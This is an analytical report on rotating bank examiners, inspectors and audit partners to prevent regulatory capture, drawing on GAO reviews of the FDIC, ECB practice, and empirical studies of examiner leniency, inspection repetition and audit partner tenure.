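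In 2020 GAO treated review of an examiner's draft by someone outside the team as a protection against capture, because the reviewer could catch an examiner who had become too lenient. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost of $3.2 billion to the deposit insurance fund. Supervisors had identified problems at both banks as early as 2018 but had not taken enforcement action. To find out why such concerns stall, GAO reviewed the files of 60 banks and interviewed 109 examiners at the three agencies.

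The complaints about managers came from FDIC examiners. GAO interviewed examiners at four banks, and those at two said managers had substantially changed or deleted their findings without asking them. One examiner in charge learned that findings were missing only on seeing the final report sent to the bank. Examiners at two banks also described biased behaviour by case managers, including possibly inappropriate informal meetings with banks. GAO recommended that the FDIC consider requiring case managers to rotate, and that managers formally consult the examination team before making substantive changes.

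The FDIC generally accepted the consultation but rejected the rotation. It replied that case managers help prevent capture, and that GAO had overlooked the other controls on them. Case managers work in regional offices and visit banks only for occasional meetings. The FDIC added that the Fed and the OCC have no similar post, so the comparison with them was unclear. It also complained that some findings appeared to rest on interviews alone.

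GAO narrowed its recommendation to case managers for banks under continuous examination, of which the FDIC had 55 in March 2024. It accepted that a rule for all case managers could be onerous when most of the banks are small and simple. It still supported rotation, saying that its 2020 review had considered case managers as a check on captured examiners, whereas the new evidence concerned the capture of managers. In June 2026 Orice Williams Brown, the acting head of GAO, repeated the recommendation in a letter to the FDIC's chair, according to American Banker's *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*.

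The interviews are weak evidence for the charge of bias. The banks were not a representative sample. Because examiners feared retaliation, GAO promised them anonymity and withheld the details, so the FDIC could not answer specific allegations. Not every unexplained change favoured the bank. In one case, examiners said that managers had added a violation to a report with no supporting evidence in the working papers, which suggests poor management, a problem rotation would not fix.

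The comparison with the OCC and the Fed is also weaker than it looks. GAO cited limits on the staff who lead the supervision of a bank, and the FDIC already rotates its own examiners in charge. GAO cited no such limit at either agency for the managers who review those leaders' work.

GAO's earlier review of files provides some of the firmest evidence about case managers. At eight small banks, GAO found five serious concerns that case managers had marked as resolved. None of the entries in the tracking system properly explained how the bank had dealt with the problem, and two described only what the bank planned to do. The FDIC later produced more detail on the other three from a different system. In another file, the examination plan listed six high-risk areas, three of them involving market risk. The report discussed none of those three, yet the bank's market-risk rating rose to the top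 grade, and the paperwork recorded that the team had followed the plan.

FDIC officials explained that reports mostly discuss adverse findings, so the team may have looked at all three areas and found nothing wrong. These were small banks, which the narrowed recommendation does not cover. Careless records do not prove favouritism, but they make it hard to detect, because a case manager who closed a concern early to favour the bank would have left much the same entry as one who was busy.

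### Physical presence or decision power?

The FDIC's argument is somewhat persuasive if capture results from daily contact. An examiner who works inside a bank for five years is more likely to make friends there than a manager who visits twice a year. Case managers also get much of their evidence from the FDIC's own examiners, so they depend less on the bank for information, which also helps protect them from capture.

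Bank executives can exert other kinds of influence from a distance, such as flattering a case manager or hinting at a job by telephone. They have more reason to win over a case manager than a member of the examination team, because the case manager can decide more. A team member who is friendly with the bank's treasurer can soften one part of the work, which the examiner in charge and the case manager will both read, whereas a friendly case manager can soften the whole report after the examiners have finished. GAO reasons similarly, listing the rotation of "staff in key decision-making roles" among the measures that make capturing an examination less rewarding, because rotation limits how much any one employee can affect.

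The FDIC's criteria require both presence and lead responsibility, so they don't cover someone with much authority but little presence. Under the same criteria, the dairy inspector who noticed the silenced alarm would have to leave after five years, while the headquarters official who removed the alarm from her report could stay for 20.

Decision power is therefore a better test than presence for who should face a compulsory limit. For people who are present but have little authority, lighter measures may be enough, such as spells at other banks and close supervision. Limiting case managers' tenure would lose some expertise, but the agency could reduce the loss by staggering their moves with those of the examiners in charge. Suppose the examiner in charge and the case manager each serve five years and each need two years to learn the bank. If they change on the same day, neither knows the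 bank well for two years in every five. If their tours start two and a half years apart, one of them always has at least two and a half years' experience. Staggering also means that a bank that wins over one of them will before long have to deal with a new person in the other post.

The FDIC could instead leave case managers in place but stop them from deciding alone. In its reply to GAO, it came close to this position by accepting formal consultation but refusing rotation. Consultation and rotation are partial substitutes, and the choice between them depends on how well consultation works.

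### Team coordinators in the euro area

Since 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has supervised the euro area's largest banks through joint supervisory teams, one for each bank, which combine its own staff with staff from national supervisors. A coordinator at the ECB in Frankfurt leads each team for three to five years, depending on the bank's risk and complexity. The ECB limits coordinators' terms even though they have no permanent desk at the bank and might well be exempt under the FDIC's requirement of an on-site presence.

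The European rule is a useful precedent for GAO in answering the objection that case managers work off site. It is less useful against the FDIC's claim that case managers are the check on the team's leader, because a coordinator leads the team, as an FDIC examiner in charge does, rather than reviewing someone else's findings.

The ECB also generally appoints coordinators from outside the bank's home country, so a French supervisor would not normally lead the team for a large French bank. Unlike a tenure limit, this rule takes effect on the coordinator's first day, so it addresses attachments that exist before a supervisor meets the bank's executives. A supervisor may already want a national bank to do well, for example, or expect to return to a job in the same capital.

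The team keeps its local expertise because it includes national supervisors who know the language and the law. But the coordinator has to rely on them, and a colleague who has followed the bank for many years can shape what a newcomer understands. Short tours make this worse, since a coordinator who needs two years to learn the bank and leaves after three is proficient for only a third of the tour. As a further safeguard, separate teams carry out the ECB's on-site inspections. Members of the bank's regular supervisory team can take part but cannot lead.

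The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority, which will directly supervise some of the financial firms most exposed to money laundering, has included an exception for continuity of expertise in its draft rules. Few people can trace money through a complicated group of companies, and without the exception a team could lose its only specialist in the middle of a case. But the exception is most likely to benefit reviewers whom nobody can replace, and a bank would most like to have those reviewers on its side. The NRC's records of exceptions to its tour limits would be a sensible model, because an agency that counts its exceptions can see when they have become normal practice.

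In 2026 the European Banking Authority, which sets common standards for the EU's bank supervisors, issued guidelines on supervisory independence. National authorities must follow them or explain why they do not. These authorities still supervise most smaller banks directly and cannot easily bring in a foreign coordinator for each one, so they have to rely more on internal rules about conflicts of interest, jobs staff take after leaving, and who makes which decisions.

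### What a newcomer would have met at the New York Fed

Any limit on tours helps only if the new person behaves differently from the old one. The best-known study of deference among US bank supervisors, which Beim wrote with Christopher McCurdy for the New York Fed in 2009, gives reason to doubt that this will happen. Beim had permission to ask anyone anything. According to PropertyCasualty360's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), the report described managers who sought consensus and passed findings through layers of vetting that weakened them. It also described examiners who were afraid to make mistakes or contradict their superiors, and gatekeepers who gained power from secrecy and used it to protect the banks.

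Examiners relied on good relationships with bankers to do their work and often believed "that a non-confrontational style will enhance that process", according to a passage quoted in Bloomberg News' *Plan to Stop Banks From Seducing Regulators Dies Under Trump*.

If the New York Fed had moved every examiner to a different bank in 2006, the examiners would still have feared the same superiors, faced the same layers of vetting, and believed that confrontation makes bankers less helpful. As newcomers, they would also have needed the bankers' help more. The gatekeepers are the only group that rotation might have changed. If they protected a bank because they had grown fond of its managers, a successor might have been stricter. But if they thought that protecting the relationship was their job, a successor would probably have learned to do the same within months.

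The findings therefore fit a shared culture better than individual familiarity, but they are not conclusive. A review of this kind cannot separate the effect of years at one bank from the effect of years at the New York Fed. Separating the two requires comparing what examiners find at the same bank before and after a change of personnel, which researchers have since attempted with ratings. The account of the gatekeepers also goes further than Beim's Senate testimony, in which he described only timidity.

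If the trouble lies in the institution, bringing in people from outside helps more than moving people around within it. The Fed does this by using staff from several Reserve Banks, and the ECB by using foreign coordinators. Counting examiners' moves between banks would not reveal an institutional problem. When GAO reviewed the OCC in 2019, the OCC assessed its risk of capture using only the tone of its press coverage and the extent of examiner rotation. An agency full of deferential examiners who all rotated on time could have done well on both measures. In August 2020, the OCC added ethics problems around later employment to its assessment.

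### Vetting meetings and written records

GAO's other proposal is for FDIC managers to meet the examination team and other specialists before changing the team's findings, as managers at the OCC and the Fed already do. The evidence from the New York Fed also complicates this proposal, because layers of vetting there helped weaken examiners' findings.

FDIC examiners complained that a manager could change a report without telling them, and a meeting makes that harder. At the New York Fed, by contrast, the group itself leaned toward caution, so each additional meeting gave it another chance to tone down a finding. Group vetting protects against one captured person when the others in the room are independent and willing to speak.

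At the OCC, vetting sessions can include senior managers, the examiner in charge, specialists, lawyers and the examiners who did the work. Examiners told GAO that they knew of no case in which their supervisory office had told them to change a recommendation. They said that any challenges came early and that participants resolved them before the draft stage. The sessions may settle disagreements on the evidence, but examiners would give the same answer if they had learned which findings were not worth proposing.

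In 2019, GAO criticised the OCC for not requiring teams to document their deliberations. GAO reported that by October 2022 the agency had changed its template, and examiners of large banks now have to record why a proposed finding was left out of the final letter. A successor can use that record to check whether findings about one subject, or under one manager, are repeatedly dropped. GAO also asked the FDIC to keep a similar record of each meeting, including any dissenting views.

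Rotating examiners have more reason to be honest when they expect someone to read their files. The FDIC weakened this incentive through its handling of records. When GAO looked in 2020, the agency generally deleted the working papers for banks with satisfactory ratings after one examination cycle and kept only the final report. Officials wanted to protect sensitive information and considered the older papers obsolete. But the deletions meant that neither a new examiner nor an investigator looking for a pattern of leniency could review several years of an earlier examiner's reasoning.

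### Reviewing the files of examiners who leave

Under a 2004 policy, the FDIC reviews the working papers of any examiner in charge who takes a job at a bank they examined in the previous 18 months. The reviewer checks whether the examiner's conclusions were sound and well supported, and whether the recommendations to the bank were reasonable.

To carry out these reviews, the FDIC has to know where departing examiners go, and in 2020 it had no process for finding out. It had stopped collecting the information in 1993, before the reviews existed, because it thought the burden outweighed the benefit. Instead, it relied on examiners to withdraw from an examination if they began negotiating a job with the bank during it. An examiner who finished the work in March and began job talks in April could leave without triggering a review. No division was clearly responsible for collecting the information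 either. The examination division referred GAO to the ethics unit's guidelines, and the ethics unit referred it to counsellors in the examination division.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked departing staff to name their new employer and automated the process in 2019. The Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Richmond collected this information systematically, while those of Boston and San Francisco had gaps in their processes.

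Even a complete system would address only the hope of a job at the bank. Rotation does little to reduce that hope, so the system complements it well. The system would not catch an examiner who goes easy on a bank out of friendship and then stays at the agency. The FDIC's policy for examiners in charge also does not cover case managers, although they can change the same reports.

### Comparing banks with one another

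In a horizontal review, examiners look at one issue, such as how banks plan for a sudden loss of deposits, at several banks at the same time. This gives some of the benefit of a fresh look while the team that knows a bank well stays in place, because examiners who have just seen other banks can ask why this one does things differently. A horizontal review can also expose a lenient team if its bank has the weakest controls but the fewest findings.

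In *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, Guynn and Williams (2026) told Fed staff in April to stop horizontal reviews of large banks unless the deputy director of supervision decides that a particular review's benefits outweigh its costs. Any that go ahead must measure banks against the Fed's expectations, not against the best practice in the group. Banks had complained that such reviews could become fishing expeditions, according to the Miami Herald's *Factbox-How Trump's bank regulators are paring back supervision*. A bank that meets the rules has some reason to object to being criticised for taking less care than another bank.

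The FDIC kept its routine recommendations in spreadsheets that individual examiners had created, with no central database. An analyst in its large-bank branch told GAO that this had limited opportunities for horizontal examinations. The FDIC agreed to track the recommendations centrally. If it also records who closed each one, it will be able to compare case managers, which would give it better evidence on whether they need to rotate than it or GAO had in 2024.

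Under the Fed's new principles, examiners must also rely on a bank's internal auditors to confirm that it has fixed a problem, and not repeat the check, if the auditors' work is satisfactory. Guynn and Williams encourage banks to tell senior supervisors when examiners don't follow the principles. Like the NRC's practice of asking utilities about conflicts with inspectors, this will mostly bring in complaints about strict examiners.

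## What changes when the examiner or inspector changes

When a new examiner rates a bank lower than the last one did, either the bank has deteriorated or the new examiner is stricter. Researchers cannot tell which from the rating alone. Comparing strict examiners with lenient ones does not solve the problem, because managers may send their strictest examiners to the most troubled banks. Researchers need cases in which the choice of examiner is unrelated to the bank's condition.

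### Two agencies taking turns

Under the Riegle Act of 1994 and later rules, state and federal supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered US banks, at fixed intervals of 12 or 18 months. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in one year, but the schedule also lets researchers compare how the two kinds of supervisor rate the same bank. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) made that comparison.

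The calendar works like random assignment in an experiment. A bank might have state examiners in 2001, federal ones in 2002 and state ones again in 2003. Its health will change over those years, but across many banks there is no reason for health to be worse in federal years. A persistent gap between the two sets of ratings must therefore come from the supervisors. Comparing each bank with itself also avoids the bias from banks choosing their charter and so, to a degree, their supervisor.

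Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did. The gap was widest in the rating for management, which leaves the most room for judgement. Under federal supervisors, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned less. Some of these changes began before the federal examiners arrived, since banks that know when the tougher examiner is due can clean up their books beforehand. If this helped them avoid downgrades, the measured gap is smaller than the real one.

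The stricter ratings seem to have been more accurate. Where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones, more banks failed, and the size of the gap between a bank's state and federal ratings helped predict whether it would later get into severe trouble.

State supervisors were most lenient where local unemployment was high, and where their agency was short of money and trained staff. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that supervisors went easy on banks in the hope of a job, a motive that had worried Beim. However, most of the banks in their study were far smaller than the ones he had studied. In the first version of *Inconsistent Regulators*, Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2012) had also suggested that state agencies, which collect supervision fees from banks, may fear losing a large bank to another state. The gap between state and federal downgrades grew with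 the size of the bank.

Moving state examiners from bank to bank would leave these pressures in place. The study compares two agencies and does not distinguish examiners on their first visit to a bank from those on their tenth, so it is weak evidence for or against tenure limits.

The 2012 and 2013 versions of the paper by Agarwal and colleagues differ on whether a strict reviewer's findings outlast the reviewer. In the 2012 version, state supervisors tended to follow a federal downgrade. In the 2013 version, they partly reversed the downgrades by upgrading more often. If the later result is right, a downgraded bank can wait for the more lenient state supervisor to return. Before the Riegle Act, both agencies oversaw a bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues found that alternating the agencies was significantly more lenient than keeping the tougher agency always present.

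### One examiner or another

The agency an examiner works for explains little of the difference between examiners' ratings. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations led by 2,272 examiners between 1998 and early 2020, at banks where state and federal supervisors alternate. Federal examiners rated these banks 0.07 points more harshly than state examiners on the five-point scale. But examiners within one agency differed from each other about as much as examiners in the whole sample did.

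Agarwal and colleagues first predicted each rating from the bank's financial data, the state and the quarter. Any difference between the predicted and actual ratings could reflect something the examiner learned on site or the examiner's own severity. To tell these apart, they looked at how far each examiner had departed from the predictions at other banks. If examiners who are harsh at other banks are also harsh at this one, the difference comes from the examiner, as long as harsh examiners aren't assigned to weaker banks. Agencies rotate examiners among the banks in a state largely according to workload, so a harsh examiner should be no more likely than a lenient one to get a weak bank. In the data, an examiner's severity elsewhere was indeed unrelated to the bank's financial condition, to how its existing loans performed afterwards, and to the severity of the previous examiner.

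By one estimate, a healthy bank that deserves a rating of 2 has a 4.2 per cent chance at each examination of getting a 3 or worse because of who examines it, and a 5 per cent chance of getting a 1, which would mean too little supervision. Only 6.7 per cent of banks rated 2 moved to a 3 at the next examination, so more than half of those moves could come from a change of examiner rather than a change at the bank.

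When a bank got a rating one point worse only because of its examiner, it raised its main capital ratio by 1.79 percentage points within a year, about a quarter of the median level, and its loan growth fell by 9.68 percentage points. The effects were about the same size two and three years later, though estimated less precisely. Other examiners had come by then, so changing examiners does not quickly undo the effects of a mistaken rating.

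Examiners usually differ by far less than a full point. Their strictness typically varied from the average by about 0.135 points (one standard deviation), which would translate into about 1.3 points of loan growth. Even this may be too high. Examiners who had rated other banks a full point more strictly than predicted rated the next bank only 0.19 points higher, so most of their apparent severity did not carry over. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025), a guide to studies of this kind, warns that measures of leniency are noisy when there are many decision-makers, and the lead examiners here averaged only six examinations each. It is fairly safe to conclude that the examiner matters, but the size of the effect is less certain.

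Much of the disagreement came from how examiners weighed the parts of a rating. On average they gave about half the weight to their view of the bank's management, and they differed over how much weight to give even fairly objective parts such as capital. Their judgement was useful, since the part of a rating that the financial data could not explain helped predict which banks would have more loans go bad. But the examiners who departed furthest from the predicted ratings forecast no better than their colleagues, and Agarwal and colleagues got better forecasts by reweighting the six component ratings than from examiners' overall ratings. A central group could therefore reduce the differences between its reviewers by agreeing on weights, without rotating anyone. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision and Regulation Report* (2025) announced changes to the rating frameworks, which may alter the size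 of these differences.

### Fairer on average, harder to predict

A team that keeps the same reviewer permanently also keeps that person's strictness or leniency. Rotation averages out these differences. If reviewers' strictness has a standard deviation of σ, and a team has *n* reviewers in turn for equal periods, the team's average treatment has a standard deviation of σ/√n. Using the examiners' figure of 0.135, this falls to 0.078 with three reviewers and 0.060 with five. However, rotation also causes a jump in strictness at each change of reviewer. The difference between one reviewer and the next has a standard deviation of σ√2, or 0.19 points.

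Banks react to this uncertainty even before anyone has treated them harshly. In states where examiners' ratings were harder to predict, banks held more capital and lent less than similar banks elsewhere. Moving from a state a quarter of the way up the range to one three-quarters up cut a bank's loan growth by 0.74 percentage points, about 11 per cent of the median. This caution is as much a response to the examiner as to the risks, though some supervisors might still welcome it.

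Individual decisions can still be wrong even if errors average out across examiners. If one examiner wrongly restrains a bank and the next wrongly leaves it alone, the second error does not repair the first. Rotation helps more with faults that last. Suppose a third of the food-safety agency's inspectors would let the dairy's silenced alarm pass. With one permanent inspector, the alarm has a one in three chance of staying silenced. With three successive inspectors who judge independently, the chance that all of them let it pass is one in 27. Rotation does not give this benefit when a decision can't be reversed by the time a successor arrives. The benefit is also smaller if the inspectors share habits, as examiners at the New York Fed seem to have done.

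Rotation also gives the central group information. If one inspector always covers the dairy, another always covers the brewery, and fewer violations are recorded at the dairy, the agency cannot tell whether the dairy is cleaner or its inspector is more lenient. Swapping the inspectors helps the agency tell, but it still has to decide which inspector is right. According to a discussion of two newer papers on the effects of examiners' discretion (Columbia SIPA, 2026), stricter examiners bring benefits such as the earlier closure of distressed banks, but they also reduce lending, and neither paper can identify the best level of strictness.

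Unplanned turnover brings the variation of planned rotation without much of the benefit. Alix's *Banks start fresh amid regulatory turnover* reports a 2026 survey in which 35 per cent of bank leaders said their latest examiner was inexperienced compared with previous years. The figure was 42 per cent among banks supervised by the FDIC, which had lost about a fifth of its staff in 2025. Bankers are not neutral judges of examiners, but when many staff leave, newer people do tend to replace experienced ones.

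### Inspectors who come back

The bank studies measure differences between examiners. Studies of inspections test whether the same person becomes a weaker check after repeated visits.

Ball, Siemsen and Shah (2017), in *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, linked 4,767 US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspections of 2,244 medical device plants between 2000 and 2006 to 2,863 product recalls. They accounted for each plant's recent recalls, products and owner. The risk of a later recall was 21 per cent higher after an investigator's second visit to a plant and 57 per cent higher after the third, according to *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017), a summary by the journal's publisher, INFORMS. Inspection results predicted recalls well only when the investigator was visiting the plant for the first time.

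Earlier research counted violations, but Ball explained in Cutting Tool Engineering's *UI study* that a lower count might mean either a better plant or a less attentive investigator, whereas recalls are hard to manipulate.

The online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* reports that in 73 per cent of the 1,570 repeat visits, nobody else had inspected the plant since the investigator's last visit. Only these back-to-back visits were associated with a higher risk of recall. When another investigator had inspected the plant in between, the returning investigator's visit was associated with a risk about 40 per cent lower, although there were only 423 such visits. Inspections were normally two years apart, so one visit by someone else implies an absence of about four years, which is also the NRC's cooling-off period for resident inspectors.

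Returning investigators recorded the FDA's most serious result, which calls for official action, as often as newcomers did. Siemsen suggested that when managers and a returning investigator know each other, the plant can relax its standards. If so, a central group that watched only for a fall in serious findings would have missed the problem.

The evidence has gaps. Investigators returned more often to plants making devices that need the strictest form of approval, and the statistical controls may not fully account for the extra risk at those plants. But neither a plant's past recalls nor its past inspection results predicted whether it would get a returning investigator. The 57 per cent figure is based on only 171 third visits. Ball and colleagues estimated that rotation would prevent about 100 recalls a year, a fifth of the total, for $800,000 in extra travel, or $8,000 a recall. That would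 be good value even if the true effect were a small fraction of the estimate. They found similar benefits from barring investigators from ever returning to a plant and from barring only consecutive inspections, which is much easier to staff.

Factory audits show a smaller effect. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries, which one company carried out between 2004 and 2009 for brands checking working conditions at their suppliers. The study compared audits of the same factory and allowed for the number of earlier audits, because factories tend to fix problems as audits accumulate. Teams that included someone who had audited the factory before recorded 4 per cent fewer violations, or 6.2 compared with an average of 6.5.

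The audit company assigned people by language, availability and the need for a qualified leader, so it probably did not steer returning auditors towards improving factories. But the measure is the one Ball distrusted, and a returning auditor might report fewer violations after learning which ones are trivial. Most audits also used two or more people, so a newcomer may often have caught what a returning colleague missed.

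Audits that the supplier paid for found 0.6 fewer violations, twice the effect of a returning auditor. Each extra training course that a team's best-trained member had taken added about 0.14 violations to the count. Longer service with the audit company also raised the count, though by less and less. Auditors keep this general experience when they move between factories, so rotation can preserve its benefit while avoiding the lower counts that went with returning to the same factory. Short, Toffel and Hugill recommended rotating staff, but several audit managers told them that sending the same auditor back saves time and money.

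A new inspector might find more violations because they are stricter or because they pay closer attention. Jin and Lee (2018), in *A Tale of Repetition*, separated these explanations using restaurant inspections in Florida. After allowing for each inspector's standards, they found that a new inspector reported 13 to 18 per cent more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit. They attributed this to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit.

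Software reviewers show a similar decline. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) follows people who check code written by AI agents before it enters a project. Over time, approval rates rose by 9.1 percentage points for code from the agent Copilot and by 3.8 points for code from another, Devin. Among reviewers whose approval rate changed by at least five points, it rose for 65 per cent and fell for 35 per cent. Reviewers also put less effort into comments, which suggests habit more than well-founded trust. The paper recommends limiting any one person's share of the reviews and giving long runs of approvals a second look. Because it tracks the same reviewers throughout, it does not test whether a replacement would do better.

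### From visits to daily presence

All the bank examiners and inspectors in these studies visit the organisations they review rather than work inside them. *Noisy Experts?* excludes the largest banks, which have standing teams of examiners, because those examiners do not rotate on the regular pattern that the method requires.

Differences in personal strictness probably carry over to embedded reviewers, since they do not depend on how often someone visits. It is harder to apply the findings about a fresh look. A visitor who stays away for four years may regain some of that freshness, but an embedded reviewer arrives only once in a tour. A resident inspector spends more time at a plant in the first few months than an FDA investigator does in three inspections. If familiarity grows with hours of contact, it could set in during the first year, long before any tenure limit applies. If it grows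 with years of acquaintance, a five-year limit might apply before it sets in. None of these studies can separate the effect of hours from that of years, because visits, hours and years all accumulate together.

The cost estimate for rotating FDA investigators covers travel but not learning time. Even if rotation is worthwhile for visiting inspectors, it could be a poor choice for embedded reviewers, who may need more time to learn the work.

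Daily presence also removes some weaknesses of visits. *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections* (Gandhi, Olenski and Shi, 2025) found that US nursing homes slackened after an inspection and worked harder as the next one approached, and that patients' survival followed the same pattern. Making inspection dates less predictable increased effort as much as inspecting 10 per cent more often. When a reviewer is there every day, a nursing home cannot time its effort this way, and a bank cannot tidy its books just for a visit. *Supervision Matters* (Columbia SIPA, 2026), a set of conference slides, cites evidence that on-site examinations and closeness to the bank make ratings more informative. That is a reason to replace an embedded reviewer with another embedded reviewer rather than a visitor.

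A direct test would compare an outgoing embedded reviewer's last year with the successor's first year at the same host, where the date of the change was fixed in advance. Resident inspectors at nuclear plants don't suit this test well, because most leave before the limit for reasons of their own, and they may leave troubled plants sooner. Examiners in charge of large banks, who have a five-year limit, suit it better. But the FDIC's 55 such banks would yield only about 11 changes a year, so detecting a modest shift on a five-point scale would take many years. Pooling the three agencies would take less time, and the database that Agarwal and colleagues used for *Noisy Experts?* already holds examinations from all of them.

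## Audit partners under five-year rotation

An audit partner leads an audit firm's yearly examination of a company's accounts and decides whether the firm can vouch for them. The company pays the firm and deals with the same partner year after year, so the partner has personal and commercial reasons to avoid a dispute over the numbers.

In auditing, the client company is the host team and the audit firm is the central group. A client can dismiss its audit firm, which a nuclear plant cannot do to its regulator. Auditing is also the best setting for studying a fixed tour, because thousands of American companies change partner on a date the law sets in advance, and mistakes in their accounts often come to light later.

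### The limits on partners and firms

American accountants have rotated audit partners since the 1970s, when congressional investigations pushed their professional body to act. By 2002 a lead partner could serve a client for seven years and return after two (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, 2017). After the energy company Enron went bankrupt and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, collapsed, Congress shortened the limit in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and the SEC wrote the detailed rules the next year.

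Under the rules summarised in the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* (2003), the lead partner and the concurring partner, who reviews the lead's work, may serve on a client's audit for five years and must then stay off it for five. Other audit partners may serve for seven years and must then stay away for two. Certain small firms can be exempt.

The seven-year group includes the "relationship" partner, who manages the firm's dealings with the client but does not lead the audit, according to SEC staff answers published by PwC (2003). While the SEC was drafting the rules, large audit firms supported rotation but asked for shorter cooling-off periods. One critic replied that a shorter period would allow a lead partner to serve it as relationship partner and then return as lead, without ever leaving the client.

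The SEC's adopting release phased in the limits, applying them to lead partners in fiscal years beginning after 6 May 2003 and to concurring partners a year later. Years already served counted toward the limit, so a company whose lead and concurring partners had both passed it lost them a year apart.

Another cooling-off period applies when a company hires from its audit team. An audit firm may not audit a company if certain of the company's managers worked on the audit team during the year before the audit begins. The federal ban on bank examiners applies to the person who takes the job, but under this rule the company loses its auditor. A company that values its audit firm therefore has a reason not to hire from the audit team too soon.

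Elsewhere, partners can usually serve longer. The international code of ethics for accountants, which many countries adopt or adapt, allows seven years in total. The partner who led the audit must then stay off the audit for five years, the partner responsible for reviewing its quality for three, and other key partners for two.

In the European Union, key audit partners must leave after seven years and may not return for three, under the rules in Chartered Accountants Ireland's *Auditing and Assurance Standards and Guidance*. Member states can set a shorter limit. The EU also limits audit firms to ten years with one client, according to Better Regulation's *Duration of the audit engagement*. This limit covers listed companies, banks and insurers. Countries can let a firm stay for up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to tender, or 24 if two firms share it, according to FM magazine's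 *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). A firm that reaches the limit must stay away for four years.

The limits are easier to compare if each is expressed as the largest share of years a reviewer could spend with one client, serving full tours and taking the shortest permitted break between them.

| Rule | Longest tour | Cooling-off period | Largest share of years |
|---|---|---|---|
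| US lead partner before 2003 | 7 years | 2 years | 78% |
| US lead and concurring partners | 5 years | 5 years | 50% |
| Other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years | 78% |
| International code, lead partner | 7 years | 5 years | 58% |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years | 70% |
| EU audit firm, without an extension | 10 years | 4 years | 71% |

The American rule for lead partners is much stricter than the rules for resident inspectors or bank examiners in charge, who could spend about 71 per cent of their time with one host. Lengthening the absence tightened the rule more than cutting the tour from seven years to five, because a five-year tour with a two-year absence would still allow 71 per cent.

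### Changing the partner or changing the firm

A new partner from the same firm inherits the firm's methods, its working papers, its interest in keeping the client and usually most of the team. If she finds an old mistake, she has to expose a colleague and perhaps her own employer. A new firm has none of these ties, and it has a good reason to find old mistakes quickly, because it will otherwise share the blame for them. But it starts with almost no knowledge of the client.

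After Enron, Congress considered making companies change audit firms, but the accounting industry lobbied heavily and only partners and staff had to rotate, according to Treasury & Risk. The question returned in 2011. James Doty, then chair of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects US audit firms, said the board still found "seemingly unrestrained enthusiasm" among auditors in its reviews. Hatfield, who had compared the two kinds of rotation with two colleagues, thought changing firms would add little. The United States still lets a company keep the same audit firm indefinitely, as CFO Dive notes, while the EU adopted its ten-year limit in 2014.

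### Audit quality over five years

Gipper, Hail and Leuz used confidential PCAOB records because American companies did not have to name their audit partners publicly until 2017, so outsiders could rarely tell when one had changed. The records cover 3,333 clients of the six largest audit firms from 2008 to 2014 and include 2,385 changes of partner at the five-year limit. These clients made up about 85 per cent of the market value of US-listed companies.

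No single measure captures audit quality, so Gipper and colleagues used six. One was the size of a company's accruals, the gap between its reported profit and the cash it took in. Accruals rest on estimates, such as how many customers will pay, and managers can use them to make profits look better. Two concerned restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. The other three were the auditor's reports of weak financial controls, faults found by PCAOB inspectors, and faults found by the audit firm's own inspectors.

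For accruals and restatements, they compared each company with itself in other years, allowing for changes in its size, debts and profits. For the other measures, they compared clients of the same audit firm in the same year. The table shows how much each measure changed with each extra year the lead partner stayed.

| Measure | Average | Change per extra year |
|---|---|---|
| Accruals, as a share of assets | 8.0% | −0.02 points |
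| Accounts that later needed restating | 17.2% | −0.1 points |
| Company announced a restatement of earlier accounts | 5.9% | −0.5 points |
| Auditor reported weak controls, among accounts later restated | 10.2% | −0.3 points |
| PCAOB inspectors found a fault, among audits inspected | 34.2% | +0.6 points |
| Audit firm's own inspectors found a fault, among audits inspected | 26.1% | +0.1 points |

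Only the change in announced restatements was distinguishable from zero. On average, then, audits did not get worse as partners stayed longer.

Gipper and colleagues argue that their sample was large enough to have found a decline. This is convincing for accruals, where they could have detected a change of 0.07 points a year, but less so for PCAOB findings, which measure audit quality more directly. Inspectors had looked at only 1,560 of the audits, and the margin of error allows for a rise in findings of about nine percentage points between a partner's first and fifth years.

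One further result points towards a decline. When Gipper and colleagues counted only the major faults found by the firms' own inspectors, the rate rose by 0.8 points a year from an average of 8.8 per cent. The rise was borderline statistically significant, and they gave it little weight because their other measures showed nothing similar. That is reasonable, since one borderline result among many tests is likely to arise by chance, but a modest decline remains possible.

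There is limited evidence that new partners bring a fresh look. Companies announced more restatements in the first two years under a new partner, which suggests that new partners bring old mistakes to light. In a year-by-year version of the test, partners in their first year with a company were also 5.4 percentage points more likely than those in their third to report weak controls at companies whose accounts later proved wrong. But accounts audited by a new partner were no less likely to need restating later.

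A smaller study by Huan Kuang, Huimin Li, Matthew Sherwood and Robert Whited had similar results. They searched 1.3 million company filings from 2003 to 2019 and found 171 partner changes that companies attributed to the five-year limit. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they saw no decline in audit quality as partners stayed and some sign of more misstatements just after a change. They urged caution because misstatements are rare and the sample was small.

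### What firms spend to keep quality steady

A change of partner creates extra work, mostly for the audit firm. Audits took 2.3 per cent more hours in a new partner's first year than in the third, and 1.0 per cent more in the second. For a typical client, whose audit takes about 6,500 hours, that is roughly 150 extra hours in the first year and 65 in the second, or less than 1 per cent of the work over five years. Two years of extra effort is at the lower end of Hatfield's estimate of how long an auditor needs to learn a client.

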